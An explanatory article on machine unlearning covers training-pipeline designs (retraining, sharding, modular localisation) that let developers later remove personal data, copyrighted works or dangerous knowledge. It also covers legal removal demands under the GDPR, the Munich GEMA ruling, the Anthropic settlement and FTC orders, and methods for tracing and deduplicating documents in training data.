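# Designing AI Training Pipelines So That Data Can Be Removed Later

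## What it means to remove data from a trained model

A language model is a program that predicts text, and nearly everything it can do comes from the documents its developer trained it on. Developers sometimes have to remove documents because a person demands the deletion of personal data, a publisher wins a copyright dispute, or a batch of papers turns out to contain dangerous information. Deleting the files from storage doesn't change the model, because training has already combined their effects in a single set of numbers. Machine unlearning is research into ways to undo the effect of chosen data on a model. Most unlearning work on language models focuses on editing the model after training. A smaller body of work arranges training in advance so that the developer can later remove data without repeating the whole training run.

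### How one document's influence spreads

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that turn an input into a prediction, and a large model has billions of them. Training starts from random weights. The training program takes a small batch of text, has the model predict each next token (a word or piece of a word), and measures the error, called the loss. For every weight, it computes a gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with the next batch.

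Developers run this loop in stages. Pretraining covers an enormous body of general text. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on smaller, chosen sets, such as examples of following instructions. Common training algorithms also keep running averages of past gradients, called the optimizer state, and use them to scale each step. The optimizer state matters for removal because two models with equal weights but different averages may develop differently as training continues, as Abdullah X (2025) points out in *Unlearning at Scale*. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer state at one moment.

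Subtracting the update made for a training example may not remove the example's effect on later updates. For example, suppose a model has a single weight, w, which is also its prediction, and each training step moves w halfway towards the example. If w starts at 0 and the model trains on 4, then 8, then 2, w moves to 2, then 5, then 3.5. The step on 8 added 3, so subtracting that update gives 0.5, whereas training on only 4 and 2 gives 2. The results differ because the step on 2 started from 5, which w had reached only because of the 8.

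The same thing happens in a real network, where all documents share billions of weights. Training on a newspaper article changes weights that also process recipes and computer code, and every later gradient depends on the changed weights. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) lists this dependence among four reasons why removal is hard. The others are that nobody has a good measure of how one example affects a deep network's weights, that training draws batches at random, and that many different sets of weights fit the same data about equally well.

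### Exact removal

Call the full training data D. The forget set F is the part of D that must go, and the retain set R is everything else. Because training involves chance, two runs on identical data end with different weights, so a definition has to compare distributions of models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the standard form. A removal procedure is exact if, for every D and every F,

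Remove(Train(D), F) has the same distribution as Train(R).

Under this definition, training on all the data and then removing F must give the same possible outcomes, with the same probabilities, as training without F from the start. Bourtoule and colleagues stated an equivalent condition in 2019 and drew two consequences from it. Different weights do not show that two models were trained on different data, and the developer need not retrain from scratch if another procedure guarantees this match. A stricter variant fixes every source of randomness and requires the weights to be identical bit for bit.

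Researchers often settle for a looser condition with two tolerances, ε and δ. For any set S of possible models,

Pr[model after removal ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model ∈ S] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. With both tolerances at zero this is exact removal again. The formula comes from differential privacy, a way of training that caps how much any one record can change the result. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, observe that a model trained this way already meets the looser condition for one deleted record, with no further work. For k records the standard bound weakens, to kε in the simplest case. Bourtoule and colleagues reject this as a substitute: they want a deleted record to have zero influence, and a cap of zero during training would leave the model unable to learn anything.

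Exact removal guarantees less about a model's behaviour than people tend to expect. A retrained model may still answer questions about the forget set, because the retain set contains similar material or because the model generalises. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a developer could remove every copyrighted image of Spiderman from the training data and still have a model that can draw something very like him. Exact removal also does not protect the people whose data remains. In *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) construct tasks in which perfect retraining lets an attacker rebuild almost the entire dataset just by submitting deletion requests. The attacker needs to control only a few records, and that number may grow arbitrarily slowly with the size of the dataset.

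Another difficulty is that "the model trained without F" can describe more than one set of weights. In the toy model, training on 4 and then 2 ends at 2, training on 2 and then 4 ends at 2.5, and putting both in one batch and stepping halfway to their average ends at 1.5. All three are models trained without the 8. For a real run, Abdullah X lists what someone has to specify before the phrase describes a single set of weights: the order and grouping of examples, the random seeds, the learning-rate schedule, the optimizer state, and the order in which the hardware adds numbers. He tested this on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. In all four deletion patterns he tried, dropping the deleted rows and closing the gaps gave different weights from leaving their slots empty.

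Fitting the retain set well does not show that the data has been removed either. A model that fits all of D perfectly also fits R perfectly, so by that test a developer could leave the model unchanged and call the data removed. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (2025) deals with models that have more weights than the data can determine. Many solutions then fit equally well, and the paper warns that some of them leak information about the forget set.

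Training in stages makes it harder to remove data by editing the finished model. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets in four different orders, then ran the same unlearning procedure on each. The loss of accuracy on grade-school mathematics differed by more than 20% between orders, and forgetting was generally slowest when the forget set had come last. For a simplified linear model, they prove that gradient ascent, which reverses the training step on the forget set, drives two models trained in different orders apart exponentially, so at most one can stay close to the retrained target. Their result covers methods that use only gradients from the forget set, and they explicitly exclude methods that change training beforehand to make removal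 possible.

### Four grades of guarantee

*Full retraining* discards the model and trains a new one on R. In the toy case, that means starting from 0 and ending at 2. The new model can contain nothing about F because it was not trained on F, and the only objection is that retraining is expensive. A developer who kept a checkpoint from just before the 8 could restart from there and reach the same 2 in fewer steps. This is called *replay*, and Abdullah X has carried it out bit for bit on a 2.8-billion-parameter model.

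*Isolation* confines the forget set's influence to a known set of parameters that the developer can delete. Suppose one weight trains on 4 and 2 and ends at 2, a second trains on 8 alone and ends at 4, and the system predicts their average, 3. Deleting the second weight removes the 8 and leaves the first at 2, exactly the value it would have had without the 8. Bourtoule and colleagues' design trains a separate model on each shard (non-overlapping part of the data), with no exchange between the models. *FlexOlmo* (2025) applies isolation to a language model made of experts, parallel sub-networks that different data owners train independently. Users can leave out any owner's expert without further training.

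In both of these grades, the guarantee follows from how information can flow during training, so no test of the model's behaviour is needed to establish it. It does depend on the developer having run the procedure as described, which cannot be verified from the weights alone. The developer also has to plan for removal in advance. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) calls sharding and checkpointing impractical once a model is trained and deployed.

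*Localisation* is a weaker arrangement that can look much the same from outside. Training encourages knowledge from the forget set to gather in a deletable part, but other parameters may pick up some of it too. If the toy model has a side weight v, used only for the 8, its prediction for the 8 is w + v. Most of the correction for the 8 goes into v, but w also shifts a little, say from 2 to 2.6, and the step on 2 then brings it to 2.3. Deleting v leaves 2.3, which is close to 2, though how close depends on the run.

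*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the technique behind much of this work, which controls which data may update which weights. Deleting part of a model can leave some of the targeted knowledge behind, so the remainder has to be measured. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish children's stories, steering Spanish into a removable part but deliberately leaving 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted that part, the model was about as good at Spanish as one trained normally on 965,000 Spanish tokens. That is an impressive result, a leak of under 1% of the unlabelled tokens, but it comes from one small model. Knowledge that a model already holds is harder to remove. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move hazardous knowledge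 out of a pretrained model's parameters and into removable experts. In its tests, the remaining parameters still accounted for 30.5 to 36.6 points of the score on a hazardous-biology quiz after the experts were cut out, and a separate cleanup step had to deal with those.

*Approximate unlearning and suppression* are applied to a finished model that wasn't prepared for data removal. Approximate unlearning changes the weights so that the model behaves roughly as if it had never trained on F. One toy version moves the final w of 3.5 away from the 8 by half the distance between them, to 1.25. The model now predicts the 8 much worse, as intended, but training without the 8 would have given a w of 2. Suppression leaves w at 3.5 and blocks the output whenever someone asks about the 8.

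Some approximate methods come with proofs. According to Bogen and colleagues, these proofs rest on specific theoretical assumptions, and nearly all of the methods were designed for classification models and do not carry over directly to generative ones. The evidence for language models is mostly experimental, and much of it is discouraging. In a relearning test, researchers briefly fine-tune a model on related data and measure how fast the knowledge returns. Shilov and colleagues ran this test on a model whose biology knowledge had been targeted with RMU, a well-known method that scrambles a model's internal representation of an unwanted topic. The model was back to normal after 13 million tokens of biology text, while models whose training data had excluded biology articles from the start needed 85 to 92 million, so most of what RMU had hidden was evidently still in the weights.

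### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

Researchers have used "unlearning" for nearly everything in the last few paragraphs, and several now object to such broad use. According to Bogen and colleagues, the word first meant removing the influence of particular training data, largely with European privacy law in mind. After generative models arrived, researchers also used it for suppressing unwanted outputs, though a person's deletion request may have nothing to do with outputs.

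Yoon and colleagues argue that "unlearning" should mean only the deletion of a precisely specified forget set, judged against a model retrained without it. They consider refusal training, output filters, fact editing and scrambling representations worthwhile, but think these different methods should have different names. Their best example is a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning traces without permission and must then unlearn them. A model that merely refuses the original questions would pass a typical test but keep the improved mathematical skill that made the traces worth taking. Under the strict definition, the model must lose that skill too, unless training on the retain set alone would have produced it.

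One objection is that users only see a model's outputs, so it is enough for the model to reliably withhold the data. Yoon and colleagues accept this where exposure is the only risk. Another objection is that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model just for comparison. They answer that a developer without a retrained reference should name the best available proxy or make a more modest claim. They would even accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, if the qualifiers determined what counted as evidence.

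In another position paper from the same spring, Triantafillou and colleagues see a similar confusion but use the terms in nearly the opposite way. They call deleting the influence of particular examples "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour when the developer has only some examples of it. The reference for unlearning is therefore a model trained without any instance of the concept.

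Removing specific records and removing knowledge are different problems, whatever they are called. A privacy request usually comes with a list of records, but a request to remove knowledge of dangerous pathogens does not, because nobody can find every relevant passage. Even a method that perfectly deletes the passages that were found may leave the capability intact. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods that worked with the full list of corrupted examples failed catastrophically with only part of it.

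### Separation against joint learning

Isolation gives proofs of removal, but developers don't isolate everything because a model confined to a single shard has less to learn from. A model that trains on all its sources together can use what it learns from one to predict another. Bourtoule and colleagues measured the loss in accuracy with 20 shards. On two simple classification tasks, accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task with a thousand categories, top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points, and removal was only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining. Starting every shard from the same pretrained model cut the loss to about 2 points, but retraining a shard can't remove data that the pretrained model learned from.

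*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a localisation design that adds a small removable module for each specialised subject, such as virology. Text on that subject always updates its module, and updates the shared weights with a probability the developer chooses. This choice involves a trade-off, because a higher probability makes the model more competent at the subject but leaves more of the subject in the model after the module is removed. With the probability set to 0.5, an 800-million-parameter model came close to matching separate models trained on filtered data, at a fifth of the training cost. The pattern held up to 5 billion parameters, but nobody has verified it at frontier scale.

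It is still unclear how much performance a model gives up when its training data is kept separable. The independently trained experts of *FlexOlmo*, once combined, outperformed a standard mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data with the same amount of computation, so separate training does not always reduce performance. But *FlexOlmo* joined experts for a few large sources to a general expert trained on public data, and a single web page is as hard as ever to remove from that general expert. Overlapping sources are even harder to separate, and Roland and colleagues concede that clean separation may be impossible by any method when an unwanted capability shares much of its substance with wanted ones. Joint learning probably also helps most in these cases. For example, a virology paper improves a model's grasp of vaccines because the subjects share so much, and removing the paper exactly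 means removing that improvement too.

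## Who asks for removal and what would satisfy them

Before deciding how much to separate its training data, a developer has to work out who might ask for removal. A man who wants a model to forget his old address, a songwriter whose chorus a chatbot reproduces, and a safety team worried about viruses want different things. For each, engineers need to know what must be removed, how many requests to expect and when, how long they have to comply, and what evidence would satisfy the requester. Regulators and courts have answered some of these questions in detail, but mostly with ordinary files in mind, and it is often unclear how the answers apply to model weights.

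### Personal data

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the European Union a right to have an organisation erase their personal data. A person needs one of six grounds, such as withdrawn consent, a successful objection or unlawful processing. The organisation can refuse on five grounds, which include freedom of expression, scientific research and the defence of legal claims. It has one month to respond, and can take up to two more if it tells the person.

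The European Data Protection Board's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) describes how organisations handle erasure requests in practice. In 2025, 32 data protection authorities investigated the subject, and 764 organisations answered their questions. Most had received no requests in the last two years, and about 70% received fewer than ten a year. More than half were public bodies, though, and a town council holds data on far fewer people than a company that trains on a large part of the web. A frontier developer should probably expect many more requests, but these figures can't be used to estimate how many.

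The survey found that some organisations couldn't find all the data a request covered because they had no map of where they kept it. Others closed a user's account but kept the data in their internal systems, or masked part of a record and called it anonymous, neither of which counts as erasure. Blocking a name in a model's outputs without changing the weights is very similar. Blocking may still be useful as a stopgap. The EDPB suggests restricting the use of data while an organisation decides on a request, and an output filter could do that until the next removal run.

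Half of the authorities also raised concerns about back-ups. Editing a back-up is not always wise, since it is meant to stay intact. In that case the EDPB wants the organisation to keep track of erasure requests and apply them again when it restores an old copy. Checkpoints are back-ups of a model, and any design that removes data by returning to an earlier checkpoint depends on keeping many of them. A checkpoint saved after the model trained on someone's page is influenced by that page, so the developer needs a list of the requests to reapply before anyone trains from that checkpoint or deploys it.

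The EDPB recommends that organisations verify each erasure and be able to demonstrate it. Some use software that automatically logs each deletion. This works well for files, but a log showing that a dataset was deleted is not evidence that the data has been removed from a model already trained on it.

Whether the weights themselves contain personal data is a separate question, which Ireland's regulator asked the EDPB in 2024. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the answer depends on the model. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the probability of extracting that data directly from the model and the probability of obtaining it through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. The assessment must consider every means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. If a developer can demonstrate that the model is anonymous,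 rather than merely assert it, the GDPR does not apply to running the model, although a regulator can still act against the original training.

This test concerns what people can extract from a model, whereas exact removal concerns the data used to train it, so a model can meet either standard without meeting the other. Suppose a man's old address appears on three websites and he asks the developer to remove one of the pages. After exact removal of that page, the model may still output the address because it learned it from the other two. A page that mentions him once may also have slightly changed billions of weights without leaving anything that anyone could extract, in which case the model would pass the test even though the page still influences it.

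If a regulator finds that a developer trained on personal data unlawfully, it can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the part of the dataset that was processed unlawfully. If partial erasure isn't possible, the regulator may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, provided that this is proportionate. According to the EDPB, regulators may weigh the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the infringement, the volume of personal data, and the technical and financial feasibility of the measure. They may also consider alternatives, such as retraining the model.

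Designing for removal changes a developer's legal position as well as its costs, because legal remedies depend partly on what is feasible. A developer who can retrain one shard in a day has a good argument against having to delete the whole model, since retraining is a much milder remedy, but can hardly argue that removing the data would be too expensive.

The opinion also says that when a company deploys a model someone else trained, regulators should look at whether it checked where the training data came from and considered any infringement a court or regulator had already found. The original developer may have to notify the companies using its model when it erases data. Removal may therefore have to reach every copy of the weights the developer has distributed, which is practical for a hosted model but nearly impossible for one that anybody can download.

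Some of the measures in the opinion take much less work than any of this. One is to wait a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it, so that people can object while the developer can still remove their data by deleting a file. Another is to let people report when a model has repeated their personal data and include the prompt that caused it, so that the developer can reproduce the problem and try unlearning techniques.

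### Copyright

On 11 November 2025, GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, won a case against OpenAI in the Munich Regional Court over the lyrics of nine songs. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, GEMA gave ChatGPT simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of the hit "Atemlos", and compared the replies with the originals. The judges concluded from the match that the models had memorised the lyrics, even without knowing what was in the training data. They held that memorised lyrics are physically fixed in the model and are therefore copies under German copyright law. They rejected OpenAI's objection that ChatGPT only strings together likely words and doesn't always give the same reply.

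German law allows copying for text and data mining. The court accepted that this covers assembling a dataset and converting it into machine-readable text, but not the training that follows. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics both in the model and in its outputs, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI also had to pay damages and disclose how far it had used the lyrics and what it had earned from them. To make that disclosure, a developer needs records of which models were trained on which works.

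An output filter can't satisfy an order to remove a song's lyrics from a model, because the copy in the weights is itself an infringement. Exact removal of the main source might not satisfy it either, since hundreds of fan pages may quote the chorus. The developer would have to find the lyrics wherever they occur in the training data.

The order is less demanding than exact removal in another respect. The court objected to reproduction, so it would presumably not matter that the songs had once made the model slightly better at German. Approximate unlearning could then be enough, if it actually destroyed the memorised text. It is less clear how a court would treat a model that never produces the lyrics, whatever the prompt, but recovers them after a few minutes of fine-tuning. GEMA would surely argue that such a model had contained a copy all along.

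The judgment was not final when Meese wrote about it, and she thought an appeal very likely. A Hungarian case pending before the European Court of Justice, C-250/25, raised related questions of interpretation. GEMA had also sued Suno, the maker of a music generator, over musical compositions, in a case before the same Munich judges.

The largest copyright settlement in the United States so far deals with files, not model weights, because of the ruling that preceded it. Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) recounts that Judge William Alsup found that training chatbots on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that the AI company Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to the rightsholders of what turned out to be 482,460 books.

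Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), Anthropic must also destroy all the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies that originate from them. It must do this within 30 days of the final judgment and certify the destruction in writing to the rightsholders' lawyers. It may keep copies that it scanned from books. A company can therefore have two copies of a novel with identical text and be required to delete only the pirated one. A developer who merged duplicates without recording where each one came from could not tell which file to delete.

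Any legal duty to preserve files also overrides the duty to destroy them. A developer may therefore have to keep, as evidence in one case, files that it promised to destroy in another. This is a realistic possibility because about a hundred authors and publishers who left the settlement have sued separately, according to *Anthropic Settlement Update*, a post on Writer Beware, a blog for authors. The sensible arrangement is to keep these files in locked storage that lawyers can access without making them available to training jobs.

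Sources conflict on whether the pirated books were used to train a commercial model. In the agreement, Anthropic states that no part of either pirated dataset was in the training corpus of any language model it had released commercially. According to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, the company used pirated copies to train its chatbot, Claude. The agreement is the better source for what Anthropic has formally committed to. If its statement is correct, there was nothing from these files to remove from the released models, though the statement doesn't cover models Anthropic hadn't released commercially.

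At least one objector asked for the deletion of AI models anyway. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín overruled this and every other objection in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated 20 July, writing that such requests "go beyond the scope of this Settlement and the remedies attainable thereunder". She was deciding whether the settlement was fair, and did not rule on whether a court could order deletion after a trial. Rightsholders keep their claims about model outputs and about anything Anthropic does after August 2025, so another court may still have to decide that question.

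Three appeals had followed by early September. Two came from law firms that the judge had left out of the fee award, as Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reported. The third came from a rightsholder whose complaints, as Writer Beware summarises them, included the exclusion of unregistered books, the size of the payments and the lawyers' fees. On these accounts, none of the appeals is about deleting models. According to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the first payments were expected to go out in the week of 23 November 2026.

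### Orders to delete whole models

American regulators have been more willing to require deletion than the judge in the Anthropic case. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy data it had harvested from Facebook users and any algorithms derived from it. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete face-recognition models built from its users' photos. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted similar terms in 2022 over a diet app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent.

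These orders are technically easy to follow, because the company deletes every model that used the data and doesn't have to measure the data's influence. They were also fairly easy to justify, at least for Everalbum, which had built its models from the disputed pictures. Such an order would be harder to justify for a frontier language model, since the disputed data may be a tiny fraction of what it trained on.

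Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor, makes this objection in *The Deletion Remedy* (2025). He argues that the remedy, in its usual form, destroys any model trained on any illicit data, however little that data contributed to the company's gains or to continuing harm, so the penalty can be grossly disproportionate. He doesn't want to abolish the remedy, and accepts that it deters wrongdoing and can stop ongoing harm. He wants courts to apply the traditional considerations of equity, such as the defendant's culpability, the balance of hardships, and whether a more tailored remedy exists.

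A court can order a more tailored remedy only if the developer has made one possible, for example by keeping a publisher's articles in a separate module that can be deleted. If the developer mixed everything together, the court has to choose between an extreme remedy and a weak one, and proportionality may favour the weak one. That would be perverse, because the developer who took no precautions would keep the benefit of the data. Following Wilf-Townsend's emphasis on culpability, a court could avoid this result by counting a failure to plan for removal against the defendant. But this seems fair only if planning was practical at the time of training, which is still doubtful for frontier models.

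### Dangerous knowledge

Sometimes the developer itself wants the removal for safety reasons. Its testers may find that a model gives detailed help with dangerous viruses, and the developer may want to remove that ability before release. Because the target is a capability, there is no complete list of documents to delete.

Suppose the developer deletes every paper about one dangerous virus. Papers on harmless relatives remain, and so do vaccine studies, cell-culture manuals and textbooks that explain why certain mutations matter. A capable model may reconstruct much of the deleted material from these, so the testers could still find the same problem even after exact removal of the papers. The developer could widen the forget set until the capability disappears, but at some point the model would start losing biology that doctors and students need. Developers who filter the data before training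 also have to decide how much to exclude.

The evidence also has to be different, because a certificate of destroyed files doesn't show what the model can do. Testers need to measure that directly, and if outsiders can get the weights, testers also need to measure what the model can do after some fine-tuning. If the developer hosts the model and controls every output, suppression may be acceptable for as long as it works. Once the weights are public, an attacker can run the model without the output filter.

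Bogen and colleagues make a similar argument that neither removal nor suppression achieves the goal of the other. Suppression doesn't satisfy people who are entitled to deletion, and removal doesn't satisfy those who mainly care about what the system produces, not least because a user can paste the missing information into the prompt. They add that much of the harm depends on what people do with an output, which changing the training data can't control.

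The legal sources also distinguish between a model and its outputs, though not always in the same way. The EDPB lists output filters separately from techniques that attempt to remove or suppress personal data after training. The Munich court's decision covered both the model and its outputs, and the Anthropic settlement covers neither. The question "how do we unlearn this?" has no useful answer until somebody specifies what the request is meant to achieve.

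### The requirements side by side

| Demand | What has to go | How many, and when | Deadline | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual erasure under the GDPR | One person's data, wherever it is | Unpredictable, throughout the year | One month, plus up to two more | A record of erasure; for weights, proof that extraction is very unlikely |
| Order from a data protection authority | Part of a dataset, all of it, or the model | Rare, after a finding of infringement | Depends on the order | Depends on the order |
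| Copyright order like the one in Munich | Memorised text, in weights and outputs | Named works, after a judgment | When the order takes effect | The model no longer reproduces the text |
| Anthropic book settlement | Files from two pirate sources, and their copies | Once | 30 days after final judgment | Written certification |
| FTC model-deletion order | The data and every model built with it | Rare, after a settlement or ruling | Depends on the order | Written confirmation |
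| Dangerous knowledge | A capability | Rare, often just before a release | The developer's own schedule | Capability tests, including after fine-tuning |

The entries on evidence for weights are partly interpretation, because neither the Munich ruling nor the EDPB's opinion prescribes a particular test. A cautious developer would agree on one with the other side before starting work.

### Three invented requests

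Three hypothetical requests illustrate these requirements. All are addressed to the developer of one large language model trained on web pages, licensed archives and scientific papers.

The first request comes from a publisher that withdraws 40,000 articles when a licence ends. It supplies a complete list of the articles, which all came from one archive. It makes the request once, and the contract allows 90 days. The publisher wants the articles deleted from storage, their influence removed from the weights, and a signed account of which models used them. It accepts that the model will still contain information about the same events from other newspapers. It also wants the developer to remove copies of the articles that some websites made without permission.

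The second is a stream of requests. Over a year, 1,000 people ask for their personal data to be erased, or about 19 a week. Each person appears on a handful of web pages scattered across the training data, and the developer has to find those pages itself. It has one month for each request. If a removal run takes a week, the developer can collect requests for about three weeks before starting one, so it needs about 17 runs a year, each covering nearly 60 people. If it could justify taking the full three months every time, it could collect for 12 weeks and need only four or five runs. Each person wants the pages removed from the training data and wants no one to have a realistic way of extracting the information from the model.

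In the third case, testers tell the developer that its model has detailed virology knowledge that should not be released. The developer has to remove that knowledge before the next release while keeping the model useful for general biology and medicine. It has some clearly relevant papers and many more that might be relevant, but no complete list. The testers will accept the result if the model does no better on detailed virology questions than a comparable model that never trained on such material, and if it relearns the material no faster than that model does.

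## Tracing each document from its source into the model

When a publisher withdraws a known list of 40,000 articles, the developer still has to work out which files contain them, which websites copied them, what data its own software derived from them, and which models trained on any of that material. Most data pipelines don't keep this information. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) points out that unlearning research takes the forget set as given, while standard tools for preparing training text discard the author's name when they convert text into tokens.

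### What to record

When a document arrives, the collecting program gives it a permanent identifier and stores this with the source, the web address, the date and a hash. A hash is a short code computed from the text. Identical texts have the same hash, and different texts almost never share one. The developer needs the identifier as well as the hash because two sources can supply identical text on different terms, as with the pirated and scanned novels in the Anthropic settlement.

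The record also needs the terms of use. For the publisher's archive, a licence field would name the contract and its end date. For a page with personal data, a consent field would give the legal ground for using the data and any objection from the person concerned. It isn't safe to copy these fields from the site that hosts a dataset. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine-learning researchers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023 and reported that popular hosting sites had licence omission rates above 70% and error rates above 50%. A developer that doesn't know the licence should record "unknown" rather than guess.

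Each processing step then has to link what it produces to what it used. A web page becomes a cleaned text, perhaps a translation, and finally a run of tokens. Many pipelines pack these runs end to end in large files, where the boundaries between sources are easy to lose. Xue's tool, OriginBlame, keeps a list of the documents in packing order with the number of tokens in each. If the first three have 500, 300 and 200 tokens, the third must occupy positions 801 to 1,000. The last link goes from the packed files to every training run that used them. (Replaying a run also requires a log of the order in which it used the data.)

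Xue tested the tool on Chinese Wikipedia. In a sample of 10,000 records, one contributor had worked on 99. A developer who knew only that this person was in the dataset would have to delete all 10,000, or 101 times as many. This comparison slightly overstates the tool's advantage, since each record came from a single page and deleting by page would have worked equally well. The Linux kernel is a better test because many programmers write in the same file. In a set of 1,000 kernel files, deleting every file that Linus Torvalds had worked on would remove nine times as many lines as he wrote.

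On the Wikipedia text, recording provenance slowed one data-processing framework by 1.3–4.0% and another by 2.1–19.0%. The second slowed by up to 41.2% on kernel code. These slowdowns seem acceptable compared with the resources training requires, but the developer has to accept them before building the dataset, because the tool can't add provenance to an existing one.

### Finding the copies

Internal links lead from the archive to the developer's own files, but not to someone else's repost of the same article. Identical reposts are easy to find because they have the same hash. Changing even a comma changes the hash, so finding altered reposts requires a measure of similarity.

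Developers usually measure the overlap between two documents with Jaccard similarity. They split both documents into overlapping runs of, say, five words, then divide the number of runs the documents share by the number that occur in either. An article of 804 words has 800 such runs. If a repost cuts the last 200 words, it shares 600 of the 800, so the similarity is 0.75. Replacing every twentieth word changes only 5% of the text, but each replacement breaks five runs, so the similarity falls to 0.6.

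Billions of documents are too many to compare pair by pair, so pipelines use a shortcut called MinHash. It applies a hash function to all the runs in a document and keeps the smallest value. The chance that two documents have the same smallest value equals their similarity, *s*. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which describes a large open web collection, repeats this with 112 hash functions, divides the resulting values into 14 groups of eight, and declares a match if all eight values agree in at least one group. The chance of a match is therefore 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) uses 20 groups of 13, which is stricter. The table shows the chance of a match under each setting for four altered reposts of the 804-word article.

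| Change in the repost | Similarity | Chance of a match, FineWeb settings | Chance of a match, Nemotron-CC-Math settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a 40-word notice | 0.95 | 100% | 100% |
| Cuts the last 200 words | 0.75 | 77% | 38% |
| Replaces every twentieth word | 0.60 | 21% | 3% |
| Adds 800 words of commentary | 0.50 | 5% | 0.2% |

On average, the first settings find two of the four reposts and the second settings find 1.4. A developer who computed the similarities exactly would find one repost with a threshold of 0.8, two with 0.7, three with 0.6 and all four with 0.5.

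Developers chose these settings to remove redundant text, where a missed copy does little harm. In a removal, a missed copy can leave the whole article in the training data. It makes sense to search with a low threshold and then check the candidates more carefully, though there may be many of them. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.4 for *Zyda* (2024), another open dataset, reduced the text left after filtering and deduplication from 1.5 to 1.3 trillion tokens.

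Earlier deduplication can also hide an article. Pipelines such as the one in *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) keep one document from each cluster of near copies, and that document may be a repost. A search for the publisher's web address then misses the text, even though it is still in the dataset. The developer should therefore keep the identifiers of the discarded copies, but shouldn't delete whole clusters automatically. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) explains that if A matches B and B matches C, all three end up in one cluster, even if A and C have little in common.

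Quotations need a different search, because a 1,004-word page that quotes 60 words of the article has a similarity to it of only 0.03. The developer can build an index that sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows, and then look up phrases as in a dictionary. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) use such an index to match a model's answers word for word against its 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, in 4.46 seconds on average. They warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. This kind of search also works less well when the text has been slightly changed. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), after the variables in longer code snippets were renamed, OLMoTrace scored 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than another method at ranking the snippets' true source.

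Missed copies have a measurable effect on the model. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word, deleted every exact copy from the training data, and retrained the model from scratch. The new model could still finish up to 40% of the passages. When they also deleted any passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a target, the share fell to about 1%, and what remained was mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

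Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, fine-tuned a model on ten copies of a 100-token passage and tested how well they could detect that the model had seen it. They scored 0.90 when the copies were identical, 0.87 when they replaced four tokens in each of nine copies, and 0.59 with only a single copy, where 0.5 is chance. The altered copies had nearly the same effect as exact ones, so a developer who removes only exact copies removes much less of the passage's influence than it seems.

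### Text that models write from the document

Developers also train on text that other models have written, such as summaries of articles or questions about them. Matching words is almost useless for finding this text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for reworded versions of programming problems. They paired each problem with its reworded version, then checked how many pairs were caught by the standard methods for removing test questions from training data. The best single method caught 6.5%. All of them together caught 10.87% of the pairs from one test and 0.57% from another.

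Spiesberger and colleagues had found the pairs by meaning. They used one model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and a second model to judge the closest candidates. Where one problem contained the other, the second model missed 30.4% of pairs in one test and 16.5% in the other. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of unrelated pairs. At that rate, if each of the publisher's 40,000 articles had 100 candidates, nearly all unrelated, the model could wrongly flag about 220,000 texts. Nobody has shown that these rates carry over from programming problems to news.

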